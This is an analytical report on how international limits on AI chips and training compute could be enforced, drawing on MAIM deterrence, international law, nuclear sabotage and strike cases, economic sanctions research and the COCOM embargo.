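The isolated state's existing 5,000 H100s could run Nvidia's location software, but only if their owner installed it. The stronger kind of offline licensing needs circuitry that those chips lack, so it would apply only to chips bought later. A protected state could avoid these functions if its patron supplied chips without them.

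New designs will not close this gap quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to spread them widely. If work started in 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, China's own factories could have produced many uncontrolled chips.

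## Sabotage and military force as enforcement

A government that finds a forbidden cluster of chips in another country could destroy it through sabotage or an airstrike. Neither requires a Security Council vote or control over the supply of chips, and both can work against hardware that a state bought before an embargo began. For these reasons, some authors who prefer inspections or sanctions still include force as a backup. According to the commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the threat of such action is "core to the effectiveness of the treaty".

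### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known argument for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, because that state could then dominate all the others. They think a government that foresaw the sabotage would not make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate.

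Under MAIM, states threaten to strike first, unlike in nuclear deterrence. The attacks would start with covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Only the last of these is deterrence by punishment, and the rest are deterrence by denial.

The argument needs three premises: rivals can see a dangerous project in time, they can disable it, and its owner believes that they would.

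### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) disputes the premise that a rival's AI progress is visible. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they may be a poor guide to a project's progress because a better algorithm can make up for weaker hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A government that watched only hardware might attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a real breakthrough. If progress came in bursts, the government might also react too late.

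Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want states to treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, as grounds for attack. They say most projections have this process taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also want states to negotiate inspections.

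The reply explains why frightened governments might attack, but not how they would pick the right target. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, argues that the appeal to inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but the government making the threat can't tell when to carry it out without inspectors.

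### Disabling the project

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from the last good copy, and attacks on hardware seldom reach all of it. He estimates that the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of a cluster of 160,000 H100s, the rest would finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 202 days instead of 180.

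Missiles could do more damage than sabotage, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are expensive, easy to spot and hard to put underground. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

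A further objection, which Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND raised, is that a state loses its project whether it gives up or suffers an attack. The threat therefore adds little to the cost of trying. Suppose a project costs 10 units, is worth 100 if it succeeds, and fails through sabotage with probability *p*. A government that weighs only the average outcome will go ahead as long as

(1 − *p*) × 100 > 10.

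Sabotage then has to work more than 90% of the time to deter the project. If it works half the time, the project still has an expected profit of 40. These numbers are invented, and less reliable sabotage might be enough to deter a cautious government. But if sabotage is too unreliable to deter the project, the attacker has to threaten something else, which MIRI considers much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defences and may avoid the most provocative kinds of research. These effects could plausibly slow a project down, but enforcing an agreement that forbids a training run requires stopping the run.

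### Making the threat believable

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a government would carry out the threat. They note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, so they would need to be very sure of the danger before they attacked.

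Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. They also argue that a threat can deter without being precise, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though the United States never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. But a threat to retaliate for an attack on a power grid is more credible than a threat to start a conflict over a training run.

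Other research gives MAIM limited support. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AI unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent someone else's, whereas MAIM relies on the state that is behind to deter its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says that fear of domination may grow as AI advances, even if nobody knows whether domination is technically possible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the United States' lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as a significant gap, and recommends threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

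Several RAND researchers propose making AI projects harder to attack instead. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI, while the United States disperses, conceals and hardens its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting progress. This approach could make war less likely, but it would make a hardware agreement harder to enforce, because concealing data centres from attack also hides them from inspectors.

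### A training limit as the trigger

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, also allows escalation to force through the protective actions described earlier, but its purpose and trigger differ from MAIM's.

| | MAIM | MIRI's protective actions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop one state from dominating the rest | Stop anyone from building superintelligence |
| Trigger | A bid for dominance, such as fully automated AI research | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, which the draft presumes when unauthorised development exceeds its limits |
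| Permitted AI development | Competition continues short of the trigger | No training above 10^24 FLOP |

The size of a training run is easier to determine than a rival's intentions or the abilities of its unfinished model. Abecassis therefore recommends setting the red line earlier, at chip fabrication or large concentrations of computing capacity. A hardware limit answers part of Arnold's objection, as long as outsiders can find the cluster.

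A low limit also leaves little time for milder measures, which MIRI's draft requires before force except in emergencies. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, so almost any breach on that scale would be an emergency. A 180-day run of 10^27 FLOP leaves time for warnings and perhaps negotiation. Once a run ends, the developer can copy the model to other sites, and destroying the chips no longer removes it.

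### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, so a MAIM threat to use missiles could be illegal even if it were never carried out. The ban has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, often citing an American formula from the 1840s under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Far fewer accept force against a danger that may be years away. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter for pre-emptive action, but its drafters say they are not experts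 in international law.

A treaty clause authorizing attacks would not settle whether they are lawful, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other agreements. A member might arguably have consented to an attack by signing, although it could dispute that consent when attacked, and a state outside the treaty would not have consented at all. Cyber sabotage that physically destroys chips would probably also count as force, but the law is less clear on operations that only corrupt a training run.

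States have more freedom to use countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act, such as suspending a trade treaty, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking its obligations. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the state taking them normally has to demand compliance first.

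The Commission gave this right to injured states and left open whether others may join in. Some have done so, as when Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although Russia had not attacked them. An agreement on AI chips might avoid the question, because the Commission's rules treat every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all of them. Its commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example.

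Any party could then respond to a cheating member without a Council vote. But a state that never joined would break no obligation under the agreement by training a model, so the parties would have no grounds for countermeasures. The coalition could still refuse to sell it chips, as long as no trade agreement required the sale.

### Attacks on Iraq and the sabotage in Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions.

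Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq never obtained plutonium from the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when it went to war with an American-led coalition ten years later. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but forced it to use a slower method. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The dispute depends partly on whether Saddam Hussein would have ordered such a programme anyway, which nobody can test. It is clearer that Iraq's later work was harder to monitor, since inspectors discovered its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

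Force later interrupted inspections in Iraq as well. UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for obstructing them. The inspectors did not return until November 2002.

Covert sabotage in Iran had less effect on inspections. Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010 by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced them and had about 19,000 installed by 2013, and IAEA inspectors kept their access to the plant. The 2015 nuclear deal then removed about two-thirds of the installed centrifuges, a larger cut that was also easier to verify, though the sabotage may have bought time for the negotiations.

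### The strikes on Iran and the loss of inspection

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel began bombing the facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran agreed in September to allow inspections of undamaged sites but stopped applying the agreement after UN sanctions returned that month.

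By late February 2026, inspectors had visited each of Iran's undamaged nuclear facilities at least once, except for a power plant under construction, but they had not visited any of the bombed ones, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February. Heavy fighting wound down in April, but most inspections did not resume. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September and had no access elsewhere, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

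In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could yield up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The location of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is also unknown. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched material, so inspectors have missed about 17 of them.

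The bombing also prevented the inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began. Nobody from the IAEA has seen the plant, and its exact location remains unconfirmed.

Outsiders cannot confirm the damage the strikes did to Iran's programme or what Iran has done since. President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and they may well have set enrichment back by years. But Grossi said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The United States now offers $20 million for information about Iran's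 nuclear work.

Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Both rounds of strikes followed critical IAEA findings. The same suspicion could undermine an AI agreement by giving governments a reason to leave some chip clusters off the register that MIRI's draft requires.

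Large AI clusters would be easier to keep track of than uranium. A few hundred kilograms of uranium can be stored in a tunnel without power, while 160,000 H100s need power to run and are harder to hide. A shipping container with 100 chips is closer to uranium in how easily it can be hidden.

### Force against the three test states

The isolated state is the easiest target. Its 5,000 H100s would need 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a strike could destroy them all if they were in one building. An embargo would then make them hard to replace. The state has no protector, so the Security Council might authorise the attack, although sanctions or inspections might then be available too. If the owner expected an attack, it could split the chips into 50 containers of 100. Working alone, each container would take 290 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but outsiders would have little chance of finding them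 all.

A patron's veto in the UN Security Council can block legal authorisation for a strike on the state it protects, but cannot physically prevent one. Russia and China condemned the June 2025 strikes on Iran but did not defend it militarily. An attacker with a permanent seat can veto any Council response to its own attack. The patron could make a strike riskier by running the data centre with its own staff on site, and could replace destroyed chips if it makes them. Whether force works therefore depends on how much the patron will risk, which the attacker may not learn until it strikes.

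Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when their nuclear sites were attacked, so these cases offer little evidence about attacking a nuclear-armed state that makes its own chips. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. An attack on Chinese data centres now would risk nuclear retaliation and would also set China back less, because it can make more chips. Huawei could replace all the computing capacity of its Horinger data centre in about five weeks at the output Epoch AI estimates for 2026.

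To stop a Chinese programme for long, the United States would have to hit chip factories as well as data centres, which would look like the start of a general war. China could damage the American chip supply by attacking TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but that too could start a war with the United States. Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke a war, since the victim may be unsure who did it or prefer not to say. An attack that reached as much of its target as Stuxnet did would delay a training run of 10^27 FLOP by about 22 days.

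## What sanctions studies show about compliance

Most proposals for limiting AI chips would have governments try economic sanctions before force. Success rates for past sanctions in several large databases range from about 6% to about half, mainly because researchers define sanctions and success differently. Only some of the cases in these databases resemble an embargo on chips.

### What compliance means

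A state complies with a rule if it does what the rule requires, whatever its reasons. A country with no interest in AI would comply with a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP without changing its behavior. High compliance therefore does not show that a rule, or the threat behind it, had any effect.

Sanctions that back up a limit on chips require compliance from both the target, which must obey the limit, and other governments, which must apply the sanctions. Neither kind of compliance determines whether the target's computing capacity shrinks, which is the purpose of denying it chips. American chip controls on China show how widely these three outcomes can differ.

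| Question | American chip controls on China |
|---|---|
| Does the target obey? | China never agreed to a limit, so it has none to obey |
| Do other states apply the restriction? | Some allies restrict chipmaking machines, but many chips reached China through third countries |
| Does the target's capacity shrink? | China's stock grew to roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though probably more slowly than it would have without controls |

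Most published success rates answer only the first of these questions.

### How the main databases count success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examines 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. It splits them into 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. Each observation gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning states achieved their goal and one for how much sanctions contributed. An observation counts as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. A partly achieved goal with a modest contribution from sanctions therefore counts (3 × 3 = 9), but a fully achieved goal with only a minor contribution does not (4 × 2 = 8).

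By this standard, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34%, were successes. Sanctions achieved modest goals, such as the release of a political prisoner, 51% of the time. The rate was 31% for weakening a rival's military potential and 30% for other major changes in policy. A government that has to give up advanced AI may feel its security is at stake, so the two lower rates are more relevant to a chip agreement.

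Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of that database. He credited sanctions with a success only if they came before a significant concession and no other explanation was more credible. Five cases met this standard. Of the rest, he attributed 18 to military force, found no meaningful concession in eight, reclassified six as commercial disputes and called three indeterminate. He also removed 30 of the database's 115 cases as duplicates or misclassified, which leaves five successes in 85 cases, or 6%.

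Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the original study, defended it in the same journal, and Pape restated his case in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagree partly about how to judge cases where governments used sanctions and force together. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they worked without force. In Rhodesia, for example, white rule ended in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions, but Pape credits the guerrilla war. Sanctions may have made it harder for the government to keep fighting without being enough to end the war.

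*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the TIES database, which lists 1,412 cases, including 567 in which governments threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The database records whether the target gave in partly or completely, the two sides negotiated a settlement, the sanctioning state backed down, or the dispute ended in stalemate. The success rate depends on which of these outcomes a researcher counts as success. Almost half the cases are purely about trade, which helps explain why Japan and South Korea are among the most frequent targets.

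The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, studied UN sanctions on particular people, companies, goods or sectors. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, describe its data. The consortium splits long-running cases into episodes and judges sanctions separately by purpose:

- coercing, which means getting the target to change its behaviour
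- constraining, which means limiting its access to money and goods
- signalling, which means marking its conduct as unacceptable, to the target and to others

It found that sanctions were effective about 10% of the time when they were meant to coerce, and about 27% when they were meant to constrain or signal.

The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest of the five. Its fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). Its researchers judge whether sanctions achieved their goals from statements by governments and the United Nations. The New York Times (2022) reported that, in an earlier release, sanctioning states fully achieved about 35% of their goals and at least partly achieved about half. Two of the database's creators cautioned that such judgements are partly subjective.

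| Study | Cases | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly achieved, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 85 cases, 1914–1990 | Significant concession that nothing else explains better | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues (TIES) | 1,412 threats and impositions, 1945–2005 | Researchers choose which outcomes to count | Depends on that choice |
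| Targeted Sanctions Consortium | UN episodes, 1991–2013 | Judged separately for each purpose | 10% coercing, 27% constraining or signalling |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1,547 cases, 1950–2023 | Goal achieved, according to official statements | About 35% fully and half at least partly, in an earlier release |

### Why the rates differ

The largest differences in reported success rates come from how researchers treat causation. Hufbauer and colleagues find that sanctioning states got at least part of what they wanted in 54% of cases, whether or not sanctions were the reason. That is close to the Global Sanctions Data Base's figure of about half, although the two cover different periods. The rate falls to 34% when only cases in which sanctions contributed at least modestly count as successes. Pape, who applies a stricter test to a narrower selection of cases, finds a rate of 6%.

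They also disagree about whether a chip embargo is a sanction. Pape excludes "strategic embargoes," which withhold critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in a rival's military, because they are not meant to change the target's mind. TIES likewise requires an attempt to change the target's policy. If suppliers withheld chips until a state admitted inspectors, both databases could include the case, but neither would include an embargo meant only to slow the state down.

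The closest evidence for that kind of embargo is the 29 observations in which Hufbauer and colleagues classify the goal as impairing military potential. Nine were successes, but in seven of those, including the two world wars, the sanctioning side also used other measures, mostly military force or the threat of it. This gives little reason to expect an embargo to disarm a major power in peacetime. The results are less informative about whether an embargo could keep a small country's stock of chips below a given number, because the researchers scored political and military outcomes rather than quantities of goods.

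Most of the databases include only cases in which governments had already imposed sanctions, so none of these rates can serve as the chance of a response in the earlier deterrence calculation.

### Hostile targets, costs and time

Sanctions succeed more often when the countries involved were previously on good terms. Hufbauer and colleagues report success in 46% of cases when relations had been cordial, 33% when they had been neutral and 19% when they had been hostile. Only nine observations involving hostile relations were successes, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave way 47% of the time and autocracies 28%, although the statistical support for an effect of government type is modest. Both patterns are discouraging for an American attempt to coerce China.

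The effect of economic damage is less clear. Hufbauer and colleagues find that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its gross national product (GNP), compared with 1.6% for failed ones. Pape finds no significant relationship in his recoded data, but the recoding left only five successes, so he would have struggled to detect one. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to bear hardship and that governments can shift the burden onto groups with little power. He reports that Iraq did not give in even though sanctions cost it 48% of its GNP.

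GNP would be a poor measure of the harm a chip embargo does. Losing access to new chips might barely affect a country's present income but prevent it from developing an industry or military capability that it expects to have in ten years. A government that highly values that industry or capability may feel strong pressure to comply, but it will also have more reason to smuggle chips and build chip factories.

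Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions lasted an average of 4.4 years and failed ones 8.4 years. They advise governments to impose strong measures at once, because a target uses delay to find new suppliers and allies. But failed sanctions may also last longer because governments seldom lift sanctions that are not working. An embargo meant to deny chips has to last as long as the limit it enforces, so the countries imposing it need to plan for years in which the target makes no concession.

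### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

A database of imposed sanctions leaves out the governments that gave in when sanctions were only threatened. Suppose 100 governments could carry out a forbidden training run and all know that sanctions would follow. Fifty never wanted to do it, the threat deters ten, and the other 40 go ahead. Sanctions then persuade four of the 40 to stop, so the database would show four successes in 40 cases and omit the ten governments that the threat deterred.

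| What a researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Sanctions that worked after governments imposed them | 4 of 40, or 10% |
| All governments that obeyed in the end | 64 of 100, or 64% |
| Governments that wanted to break the rule but obeyed because of sanctions | 14 of 50, or 28% |

These numbers are invented. The last row measures what sanctions achieved, but nobody can observe this directly, because a government deterred by the threat of sanctions looks the same as one that was never interested.

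TIES partly corrects this problem by including threats. The New York Times reports that counting threats as well as imposed sanctions raises the overall success rate. But Morgan and colleagues include only explicit threats against a particular state. When a law threatens every country that might break a rule, TIES includes a country only if it is breaking the rule when the law passes or breaks it later. Counting every country that kept the rule would greatly overstate the threat's effect, but leaving them all out means that TIES misses most of the effect of a standing rule, such as a ban, backed by a fixed penalty, on training above 10^25 FLOP.

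Nicholas Miller looked for this hidden effect in nuclear policy. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat credible by writing it into law, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to stop those already under way. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

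Miller also found that the states most dependent on the United States were the least likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the policy began. Fear of sanctions could explain this pattern, but dependence on the United States often came with military protection, which reduced a government's need for its own bomb. Suppliers also tightened controls on nuclear exports in the 1970s. Miller's evidence makes a strong deterrent effect plausible but does not fully separate it from these other factors.

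In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller argues from the cases of Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing nuclear weapons programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Pape nevertheless counts the pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a failure, because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. The United States finally forced Taiwan to end its weapons programme in 1988, so whether the pressure counts as a success depends partly on the period assessed.

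For AI chips, Miller's findings suggest that penalties would work best if governments announced them before a state had invested heavily in forbidden training. The isolated state, which imports all its chips, fits his pattern well. China does not, because it already has a large AI programme and makes some of its own chips. The protected state is in between, since it may depend more on its patron than on the coalition. The analogy with nuclear weapons is also weaker for low training limits, because starting a weapons programme is a major national decision, whereas a company with 160 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP during ordinary work.

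### Who undercuts sanctions

A sanctions-buster is a third state that makes up for what others withhold from a target. Early's *Busted Sanctions*, a study of over 60 years of American sanctions, identifies such states as the main reason sanctions fail. Some trade with the target, mainly because their companies profit. Others provide aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union and later Venezuela did for Cuba.

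Hufbauer and colleagues use the term "black knight" for a state that gives a target this kind of offsetting assistance. Their percentages imply that sanctions succeeded in 8 of 39 observations with such help (about 21%) and 62 of 165 without it (38%). The gap is wider for sanctions aimed at military impairment and other major policy changes, which succeeded in 2 of 15 observations with help (13%) and 17 of 47 without it (36%).

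Outside help may not account for the whole difference. Targets with a powerful patron were often hostile to the sanctioning state anyway, and long disputes give a patron more time to step in. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early explains that previous statistical tests of aid to sanctioned states gave inconsistent results. He instead considers the patron's aid alongside all the other aid the target receives, which is sensible because a generous patron may only replace what other donors have withdrawn.

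The states whose trade most undermines sanctions can be allies of the state imposing them. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of course notes, quotes Early's argument that allies cooperate when it costs them little but use the alliance as cover for trade when the profits are high. He considers rich, democratic allies with competitive companies, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, the most likely to replace lost American trade. Aid to sanctioned states more often comes from wealthy ideological opponents of the United States. Researchers still dispute which states become sanctions-busters, and their findings can change with the statistical model they use.

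Sanctions-busting in AI chips would differ from most of the trade that Early studied. If the United States stops selling wheat or lorries to a country, an ally can sell its own. Few countries make advanced AI chips, so most trade-based busters would have to resell chips bought from the coalition or rent out access to them. The coalition could threaten to cut off the buster's supply. That threat would not work against a patron with its own chip factories, such as China. It would also be hard to use against an ally such as the Netherlands, because the coalition needs its chipmaking machines.

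Using data up to 2023, Yalcin and colleagues find that sanctions on Russia reduced its trade with the sanctioning countries by a statistically significant but relatively small amount, on average. Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey became cheaper, which may have offset the loss. The estimated reduction is an average for all goods, and a particular component can still be scarce when total trade is stable.

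### Whether larger coalitions work better

Early statistical studies found that sanctions worked less well when more countries joined. The 2007 edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* no longer finds a difference overall, as successes and failures have the same average score for international cooperation. Coalitions did better when the goal was major, but when goals were modest, the successful cases had less cooperation than the failures. A state may well look for partners only when it faces a difficult target, which would make cooperation look less useful than it is.

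Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines how governments keep a sanctions coalition together. She argues that institutions help because members that abandon the sanctions risk losing other benefits of membership. In 1982, for example, Britain kept most of its European partners committed to sanctions against Argentina partly by making concessions in a dispute over the European Community's budget. Her study is more useful for predicting whether other states will apply sanctions than for predicting whether the target will give in.

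In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Daniel Drezner argues that sanctions coalitions are weakest after their members have agreed to act. Each member is tempted to resume trade and let the others bear the cost, and if the target expects this, it will wait rather than concede. He finds that coalitions backed by an international organisation are less prone to this backsliding.

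In 2009, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used the TIES data to test several explanations for the apparent success of unilateral sanctions, according to the summary site PoliSciData. They found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. The explanation that fit best took account of how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution was involved. In later tests that varied the other factors in the statistical model, Bapat et al. found that an institution's involvement and high costs to the target were the most consistent predictors of success.

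The evidence in Hufbauer and colleagues' data is thinner. An international organisation supported the sanctions in about a fifth of the successes and about a fifth of the failures. Sanctions aimed at military impairment or other major changes succeeded in 5 of 12 observations with an organisation's support and 14 of 50 without it, but one or two different outcomes would change that comparison a great deal. The data cover support only from organisations to which the target belonged. MIRI's draft agreement would create such an organisation for its members, but a club of chip suppliers that excluded the target would not qualify.

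Still, Drezner's explanation does not depend on whether the target is a member. A permanent secretariat that reported each member's exports and compensated members for lost trade could help suppliers resist the temptation to resume sales. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now each administer their own controls, which provides little protection against the backsliding Drezner describes.

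### Whether states keep the treaties they sign

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their promises without sanctions, which would make sanctions less important. They reason that states help write the treaties they join, so they seldom accept terms that conflict badly with their interests. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by routine rather than recalculating its value each day, and most governments feel an obligation to obey the law.

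Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to vague rules, weak administration and the time it takes to change an economy. Punishing a state for these breaches would do little good, and sanctions also burden the states that impose them. They prefer to manage compliance by publishing information, settling disputes over what a rule means and helping states that lack the means to comply.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because their treaties require little of them. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty while others comply, so deeper treaties need stronger punishment. Governments that know they cannot punish each other will sign shallow treaties, and researchers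 will then observe high compliance with almost no enforcement.

In the earlier deterrence example, a patron's veto reduced the expected penalty to 16. That penalty would still deter a breach worth 10 but not one worth 50, so an undemanding limit on chips could appear to work well.

Research on monetary agreements shows why it is hard to infer a treaty's effect from its members' compliance. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these states were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference came from which states chose to sign, since many had already met the conditions. The treaty may therefore have changed states' behaviour less than their compliance suggests.

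The compute threshold determines how deep an AI agreement would be. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a limit of 10^27 would have allowed it, while a limit of 10^24 would have forced its developer to use about 500 times less compute. An agreement with the higher limit would become deeper as companies planned larger runs, so full compliance in its first years would be weak evidence that states would obey it later.

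The two views predict different patterns of violation. If Chayes and Chayes are right, breaches of a strict chip limit should be most common at the start, while governments are building registers, training inspectors and arguing over what counts as a training run. Clearer rules and technical help should reduce them. If Downs and colleagues are right, breaches should increase as the gap widens between the training the limit allows and the training states would otherwise do, and administrative help should make little difference. Russia voted for a ban on North Korean workers and broke it once it had more use for them, which fits the second prediction better.

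MIRI hopes that alarmed leaders would comply with even a very strict limit, which is compatible with Downs and colleagues' reasoning. They argue that punishment is needed because of the temptation to cheat rather than the size of the sacrifice, and leaders who feared superintelligence would feel little temptation.

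## Past embargoes on technology: the Soviet bloc, Iraq and Russia

Success rates are a poor guide to how far an embargo limits a target's capacity. The technology embargoes on the Soviet bloc, Iraq and Russia left enough evidence to judge this more directly. They also differ in who could block them and who could supply the target.

| | Soviet bloc (COCOM), 1950–1994 | Iraq, 1990–2003 | Russia, since 2022 |
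|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Unanimity among Western allies | Security Council vote, with a new vote needed to lift the embargo | Each coalition member's own law |
| Main leak | Espionage and diversion through front companies | Oil smuggled to neighbouring countries | Resale through China and Hong Kong |
| Effect on capacity | Soviet computing stayed 5 to 10 years behind, largely for domestic reasons | Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons by 2003 | Chips cost more, but missile production rose |
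| Closest test state | Self-supplying power | Isolated state | Protected state |

Russia fits its column least well because it has its own Security Council veto. But like the protected state, it depends on other countries for advanced chips.

### How COCOM worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) tried to keep Western technology with military uses out of communist countries. It grew from seven members to 17. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study for the US Congress, describes COCOM as a gentlemen's agreement that its founders probably never wrote down. Members had no legal duty to follow COCOM's decisions, and it had no power to punish them.

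COCOM kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods that also had military uses. The industrial list, which included computers, caused most of the disputes. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country needed an exception. Its government took the request to Paris, where delegates met every week and had to approve it unanimously.

In 1977 COCOM considered 1,087 requests for exceptions. It approved 836 and rejected 31. Applicants withdrew 44, and the rest were still pending. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 rejected cases, but it also submitted 419 of the requests. American companies led the world in computers, which made up most of the approved exceptions by value.

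The high approval rate is weak evidence that the veto had little effect, because it excludes cases that governments kept away from the committee. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they often did this with difficult cases, either because they decided that a sale needed no permission or preferred to settle it between national leaders. Britain bypassed the committee when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. A government could also override a refusal by claiming a national interest, but this happened only about 12 times in 30 years.

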